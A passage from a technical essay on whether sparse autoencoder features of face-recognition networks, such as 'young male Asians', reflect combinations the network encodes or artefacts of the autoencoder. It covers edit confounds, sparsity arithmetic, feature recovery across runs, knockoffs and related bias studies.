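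"White" is easier to test, since bald men of other races are common. DeepFace's labels for the photographs that activate the feature most strongly suggest that it doesn't require a white face. The feature could still respond somewhat more to white men than to other bald men, in which case "white" would describe a difference in response strength rather than a requirement.

An idle word, one naming a trait that doesn't affect the feature's response, matters only for some uses of the label. Keeping "men" does little harm if the label is used to describe which photographs in Glint360K activate the feature, but predicting the response to a woman having chemotherapy requires knowing whether being male affects it.

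### When one edit changes two attributes

A man without his beard often looks younger. If the "older men, beards" feature responds to apparent age, removing the beard in an edited image could stop the feature from responding even if the beard itself contributed little. Rot and colleagues report that they left all other attributes intact, but they give no measurements of apparent age before and after the edit. Adding hair to a bald man also tends to make him look younger, and the hair's colour and texture can change his apparent race.

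For an additive encoder sum, the analyst can separate the two effects. Suppose a beard adds 0.8 to the sum and each year of apparent age adds 0.04. If a shave makes a man look eight years younger, the sum falls by

0.8 + 8 × 0.04 = 1.12,

and more than a quarter of the fall comes from age. To check this, the analyst can edit the shaved face again, adding wrinkles or grey hair until annotators give it the original age. If the feature comes back, age was doing much of the work.

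How researchers edit a face can change the result, even when the attribute has the same name. *CounterFace* (2024) introduces a set of faces with single-attribute edits for each demographic group and compares its results with those from the earlier synthetic faces. In the earlier set, changing the smile made ArcFace fail to match 50.3 per cent of the pairs of Black women, its worst result for any group. In CounterFace, Black women had much lower error rates than other groups for the same attribute. The two sets use entirely different faces and editing methods, so the exact cause of the difference is unknown. *CounterFace* recommends keeping unintended changes to a strict minimum.

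Race, gender and age are harder to edit than beards. Making a young man look like a young woman usually also changes hair, eyebrows and makeup. Changing apparent race changes the template a lot, as Todorov and colleagues found when they pushed templates towards "East Asian". An analyst who rejected every edit with a low template similarity would reject most of the edits needed to test the label "young male Asians". It makes more sense to accept the large change and compare it with control edits that change the template by the same amount.

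### A full test of "young male Asians"

A thorough test would combine matched groups of real people with edits to individual faces.

1. Before looking at any activations, define each word and its absence, for example by comparing people aged 20 to 29 with people aged 50 to 59.
2. Collect at least 100 people for each of the eight groups, with one photograph each. Match the groups on pose, lighting and quality, and check the attributes by hand.
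3. Record the activation and the encoder sum for every face. Calculate the main effects and interactions from both, and compare them with the results for shuffled labels.
4. Take about 60 young Asian men who activate the feature, all of them different people. Edit each face three times, changing only age, only gender or only race.
5. Edit near misses in the other direction. Make older Asian men look younger, Asian women look male, and young men of other races look Asian.
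6. Make control edits to the same faces that change nothing in the label but move the templates about as far.
7. Have annotators who don't know the purpose of each edit rate the age, gender and race of every edited face, and redo the edits that changed more than one of them.
8. Repeat the edits with a second tool, in case the first leaves traces that the network can detect.

Sixty people is a useful number for the fourth step, because if an edit silences the feature for all of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail for fewer than 5 per cent of similar people.

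The edits in the fifth step add the missing attribute to a face that otherwise fits the label, which shows whether the attributes in the label are enough to activate the feature. Rot and colleagues did not try this with any feature. They always started from faces that fitted the label and removed an attribute, which shows whether the feature depends on that attribute.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
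|---|---|
| Changing gender lowers the encoder sum no more than the control edits do | "Male" is an idle word |
| Each of the three changes silences the feature, but the encoder sum has no interaction | An additive sum with a high threshold |
| The encoder sum has a clear three-way interaction | The template itself combines the attributes |
| Removing any attribute silences the feature, but adding the missing one to a near miss rarely activates it | The feature needs something that the label leaves out |
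| Control edits silence the feature as often as the others | The edits say little about the label |

More than one of these results can hold at once. The fourth is quite likely for "young male Asians", because most young Asian men in the collection seem not to activate the feature. To allow for this, the analyst could also edit each activating face to create a near miss, then reverse the edit with a different tool. If the feature stops activating after the first edit and activates again after the second, the edited attribute matters for that face, even if the label leaves out whatever separates him from other young Asian men.

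## Whether the combination belongs to the network or to the sparse autoencoder

A label could pass every test in that list and still describe the sparse autoencoder better than it describes AdaFace. An autoencoder can lower its training penalty by giving young Asian men their own entry, even if AdaFace represents youth, maleness and Asian appearance along three separate directions.

### Why one entry costs less than three

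Suppose the network represents "young" and "male" as perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, so that a young man's template is u + v. An autoencoder with one entry per attribute rebuilds this template from two activations of 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations, which here is 2. A single entry for young men, with the length-1 direction (u + v)/√2, would rebuild the same template from one activation of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41. With three attributes, the penalty is 3 for separate entries and √3, or about 1.73, for a combined one.

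The comparison assumes that every decoder direction has length 1. Without that rule, training could double the length of every direction and halve every activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the features.

The dictionary also needs room for 126 entries if each combination of FairFace's seven races, nine age bands and two genders has its own, compared with 18 if each category does. AdaFace's JumpReLU autoencoder had enough room, since about 22,000 of its 65,536 entries were never active during training.

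The attributes don't have to be equally strong. If a face's template is au + bv, with a larger than b, the combined entry can supply b of each and the entry for u can supply the rest. The total is a + 0.41b, which is still less than the a + b needed with separate entries.

The penalty for an exact reconstruction can't be smaller than the length of the template (measured from the decoder's constant), and a single entry pointing at the template reaches this minimum. The penalty therefore favours ever narrower features until the dictionary has no entries left. A feature for one person, like those Rot and colleagues rejected, is close to the end of that process. The "young male Asians" feature may be partway through it, since its 256 strongest photographs show only 50 people.

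This calculation applies to a penalty on the sum of activations, but "young male Asians" came from a JumpReLU autoencoder and "bald white men" from a TopK one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how these designs differ. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active entries, so replacing three entries with one cuts their penalty by two-thirds. In a TopK autoencoder, a combined entry frees two of the k places for other details of the face. But one combined entry can't rebuild every template exactly when the strengths of the attributes vary from face to face, and the extra entries needed to correct the errors can cancel the whole benefit.

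### Toy models with known attributes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on a network whose inputs they had designed. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, much as an object has one colour and one shape. The network compressed the four features into two numbers. It stored each pair on its own axis, with the pair's two features at opposite ends. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the two numbers.

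When the two features in an input always had equal strength, most of the autoencoders' directions stood for pairs, and only one of five training runs found even one of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders found the pairs even more cleanly. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty did not reliably help. An extra penalty on features with similar directions didn't help either, because the directions of the four pairs are as far apart as those of the four original features.

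A reader of the post objected that the equal-strength inputs all lie on the diagonals between the two axes, so the pairs are the natural description of that data. Anders agreed that those autoencoders weren't really finding "composed features". Another reader argued that nothing in the autoencoder's training data identified the original axes.

In another version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, which avoids part of this objection. More autoencoders then found the original features, but many still didn't. Every photograph of a face shows an age and a gender together, so faces are closer to the versions in which features always came in pairs, and the readers' objection applies to them too. If a collection contained only young men, old men, young women and old women, the list of groups wouldn't show whether the "true" features were the four groups or the two attributes.

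Real faces also have many more combinations than the toy inputs. Two sets of n features give 2n single features but n² pairs, and these numbers are equal only when n is 2. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to return to learning single features as each pair becomes rarer. They also suspect that strongly correlated features could bring the problem back, and baldness and being male are strongly correlated.

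### Taking large features apart

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real network, the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained eight autoencoders on one of its layers, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

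Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Some of the other features each resembled several features in the smallest dictionary, as a combination would. A feature can also split into narrower ones. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits.

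They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large autoencoder, to see whether each direction was a sum of simpler ones. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

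However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest may be detail that it was too small to capture, or something about Einstein that the general parts leave out. An analyst who split the "young male Asians" direction into "young", "male" and "Asian" would face the same uncertainty. The remainder could be an interaction between the attributes or the appearance of the particular men who activate the feature.

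The published features for faces fit the idea of splitting. Todorov and colleagues found a feature for "East Asian" in dictionaries of 8,192 entries, while the examiners found one for "young male Asians" in a dictionary eight times as large. But Todorov and colleagues searched for that single attribute, and the examiners looked only at rare features, so the difference may come from how they searched.

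### Whether the same features come back

If a combination belongs to the network, it should reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether features reappear in autoencoders trained on three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and matched each feature to one from an autoencoder trained on 500 million, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as recovered if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

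| Autoencoder | Activations used | Both pairings agree | Feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The autoencoders trained on less data rebuilt the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, even though they recovered fewer than half of its features. Rot and colleagues report good reconstruction for all eight of their autoencoders, but this is therefore no evidence that the same features would reappear if the autoencoders were retrained. Agreement between the pairings is also weak evidence, since in one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the 5-million autoencoder responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

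Ghosh and colleagues prove that two training runs will end up with the same features as the data grows, but only if a single set of features minimises the training objective. If a dictionary of single attributes and a dictionary of combinations both minimise it, different runs may learn different dictionaries, even with more data.

Their review of earlier work includes a study by Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed (the number that sets an autoencoder's starting weights) and got substantially different features from the same data. It also covers a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional spaces that recur across seeds. For faces, this could mean that a space containing youth, maleness and Asian appearance appears in every run, while the particular direction for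 young Asian men appears in only some. The label would then describe one of many ways to divide a space that exists in the network.

### False discoveries

Testing every feature in a large dictionary also produces false positives. If an analyst tested 65,536 features for a three-way interaction at the 5 per cent significance level, and none of them had one, about 3,300 would still test positive.

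Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls such errors with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no connection of their own with the label under study. A classifier receives both, and each feature j gets the score

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ⱼ its weight on the copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are accidents.

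Enkhbayar applied this to 512 features of the small language model Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries on average. The other 75 per cent may encode something other than sentiment, or have effects too small to detect, though Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations.

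The method would need changes before it could test "young male Asians". Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a similar filter would probably discard a feature that is active on at most one photograph in a thousand. The copies also follow a bell curve, so they poorly imitate a feature that is nearly always zero. Even a suitable version would show only that the feature is related to the label, not whether the network or the autoencoder had formed the combination.

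*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) suggests that readable features may not require a trained network. An analyst could therefore add to the random-direction control by showing the examiners features from a copy of AdaFace with random weights. If "bald white men" appeared as often among those features, the label would depend little on what AdaFace learned.

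### Compound groups without a sparse autoencoder

*Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) provides the best evidence that sparse autoencoders don't create these combinations from nothing. It introduces LatentAlign, which searches for groups of faces along directions in template space without using a sparse autoencoder or needing attribute labels.

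The search starts from a small set of very similar faces. It averages their templates, giving each person equal weight however many photographs they have, and scales the average to length 1 to get a direction. It then adds the face in the collection whose template has the highest cosine similarity to this direction, recalculates the direction, and repeats until no remaining face is similar enough. As the group grows, the direction depends less on any one person's features and more on those the group shares.

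Serna ran it on templates from ArcFace and three other networks, using Racial Faces in the Wild, which has about 10,000 photographs in each of four racial categories. The groups included blonde white women, young Indian women, Indian men with turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. The table gives ArcFace's false match rate within each group, at a threshold where the rate for the whole collection was 0.1 per cent. The middle column gives the rate within groups of the same size that Serna chose using attribute labels.

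| Group | Chosen by labels | Chosen by LatentAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Indian men with turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, black and white | 14.5% | 31.8% |

Part of the increase comes from how LatentAlign chooses faces. If every template has length 1 and counts equally, the average similarity over all pairs in a group is the square of the group's average similarity to its shared direction. Faces chosen for being close to that direction are therefore close to one another, which raises the false match rate. But this doesn't explain why the groups share an age, a gender and a race. ArcFace must place people who share all three near one another, and no sparsity penalty was involved.

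Serna also moved templates from another collection, CelebA, along the direction for blonde white women and turned them back into pictures. A classifier's scores for blond hair, youth, being female and being white rose, while its score for wearing a hat hardly changed. The results for other directions were less consistent. Moving women's templates towards either group of men did not make the women look male, so "men" may add nothing to those two labels. Serna suggests that the picture generators probably caused such irregularities.

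### Why a shared direction is not a dedicated feature

Any group of faces has an average template, so finding a direction for young Indian women doesn't show that the network has a feature for them. Suppose the network adds three directions of length 1, at right angles, for "young", "Indian" and "female". The average template for young Indian women then lies along the sum of the three. A face with all three attributes extends 1.73 along that direction, one with two extends 1.15, and one with a single attribute extends 0.58. If faces were ranked along this direction, LatentAlign could find young Indian women at the top even though nothing in the network responds specifically to the combination. A sparse autoencoder would also learn this direction for a combined entry, so agreement between the two methods wouldn't show whether the network has a feature for the combination.

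Linear probes have the same limitation. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) studied VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, three networks trained to recognise everyday objects. For selected layers, they trained a linear classifier to sort FairFace photographs into all 126 combinations of race, age and gender, with at most 128 photographs per group. The layers separated ages best. They separated ethnicities and genders less strongly, and separated genders mainly in middle-aged groups.

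A linear classifier can separate combinations even if the layer represents every attribute on its own. Let w with a subscript be the list of weights that scores a face for one attribute. The classifier can score young Indian women with

w(young, Indian, female) = w(young) + w(Indian) + w(female),

and do the same for every other group. The group with the highest total is then the one that combines the best-scoring age, race and gender. High accuracy on all 126 groups would therefore be compatible with purely additive coding.

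The result for gender suggests an interaction more strongly, because it means the difference between men and women depends on age. But it may only reflect the photographs, since the faces of small boys and girls differ less than those of adults. These networks also never learned to recognise people, so Krug and Stober's results are indirect evidence about face templates.

### Two networks and one set of photographs

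Rot and colleagues offer a different argument that their features belong to the networks. They report that AdaFace and SwinFace share many concepts despite their different designs, loss functions and training sets, and take this as a sign that the two networks converged on similar representations.

None of the published labels appears for both networks. The autoencoders also had much more in common than the networks did, since they used the same four designs and the same collection of photographs. If both networks coded age, gender and race additively, the autoencoders' shared pressure towards sparsity could produce the same combinations from both sets of templates. A shared concept would then be good evidence that both networks encode the attributes, but not that either has a dedicated feature for the combination.

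Training one network's autoencoder on a different collection would make the comparison more informative. The analyst could then run new photographs through both and check whether the two "young male Asians" features are active on the same people, since two features with the same label can respond to entirely different young Asian men.

### Changing the dictionary, the sparsity and the seed

Training many autoencoders on the same AdaFace templates, with different dictionary sizes, required sparsity and random seeds, can decide between the two explanations. The table lists the results that would favour each one.

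| Change | The templates combine the attributes | The autoencoder combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionary | The feature survives, or the faces it responded to become harder to rebuild | Features for "young", "male" and "Asian" replace it and rebuild those faces equally well |
| Less sparsity | The feature survives | Single-attribute features replace it |
| New seed | A closely matching feature returns | Different runs divide the same faces in different ways |

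A small dictionary could also lose a real combination because it is rare. Leask and colleagues' insertion test can separate the two cases. If adding the "young male Asians" feature to the small autoencoder improves its reconstruction of the faces that activate the feature, then the feature carries information that the small dictionary lacked.

The analyst can judge whether a feature has returned by applying the similarity threshold of 0.7 from Ghosh and colleagues and checking how much the photographs that activate the two features overlap. A match at 0.7 is very unlikely by chance, because the closest of 65,536 random directions in a 512-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.2 to a given feature.

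The experiment would take about five days on one graphics card. Four dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and five seeds make 60 training runs, and each run took Rot and colleagues about two hours. They have already varied the sparsity in their search for good settings, with values of k from 50 to 10,000 for the TopK autoencoders. If they kept those models, part of the comparison needs no new training.

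A feature that splits into single attributes would be strong evidence against a dedicated combination in AdaFace. A feature that stays combined is harder to interpret, because the same pressure to combine attributes applies in every run. In the toy models, the pairs remained despite changes in both the seed and the strength of the penalty.

As a further control, the analyst could sort the training faces into the eight groups of the factorial design and shift each group's templates so that the group averages become additive, with no interactions left. The differences between people within a group would stay the same. If an autoencoder trained on these altered templates still produced a feature for young Asian men, the feature wouldn't depend on an interaction in the group averages. If the feature disappeared in repeated runs on the altered templates but kept appearing in runs on the originals,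 the combination would very probably come from AdaFace.
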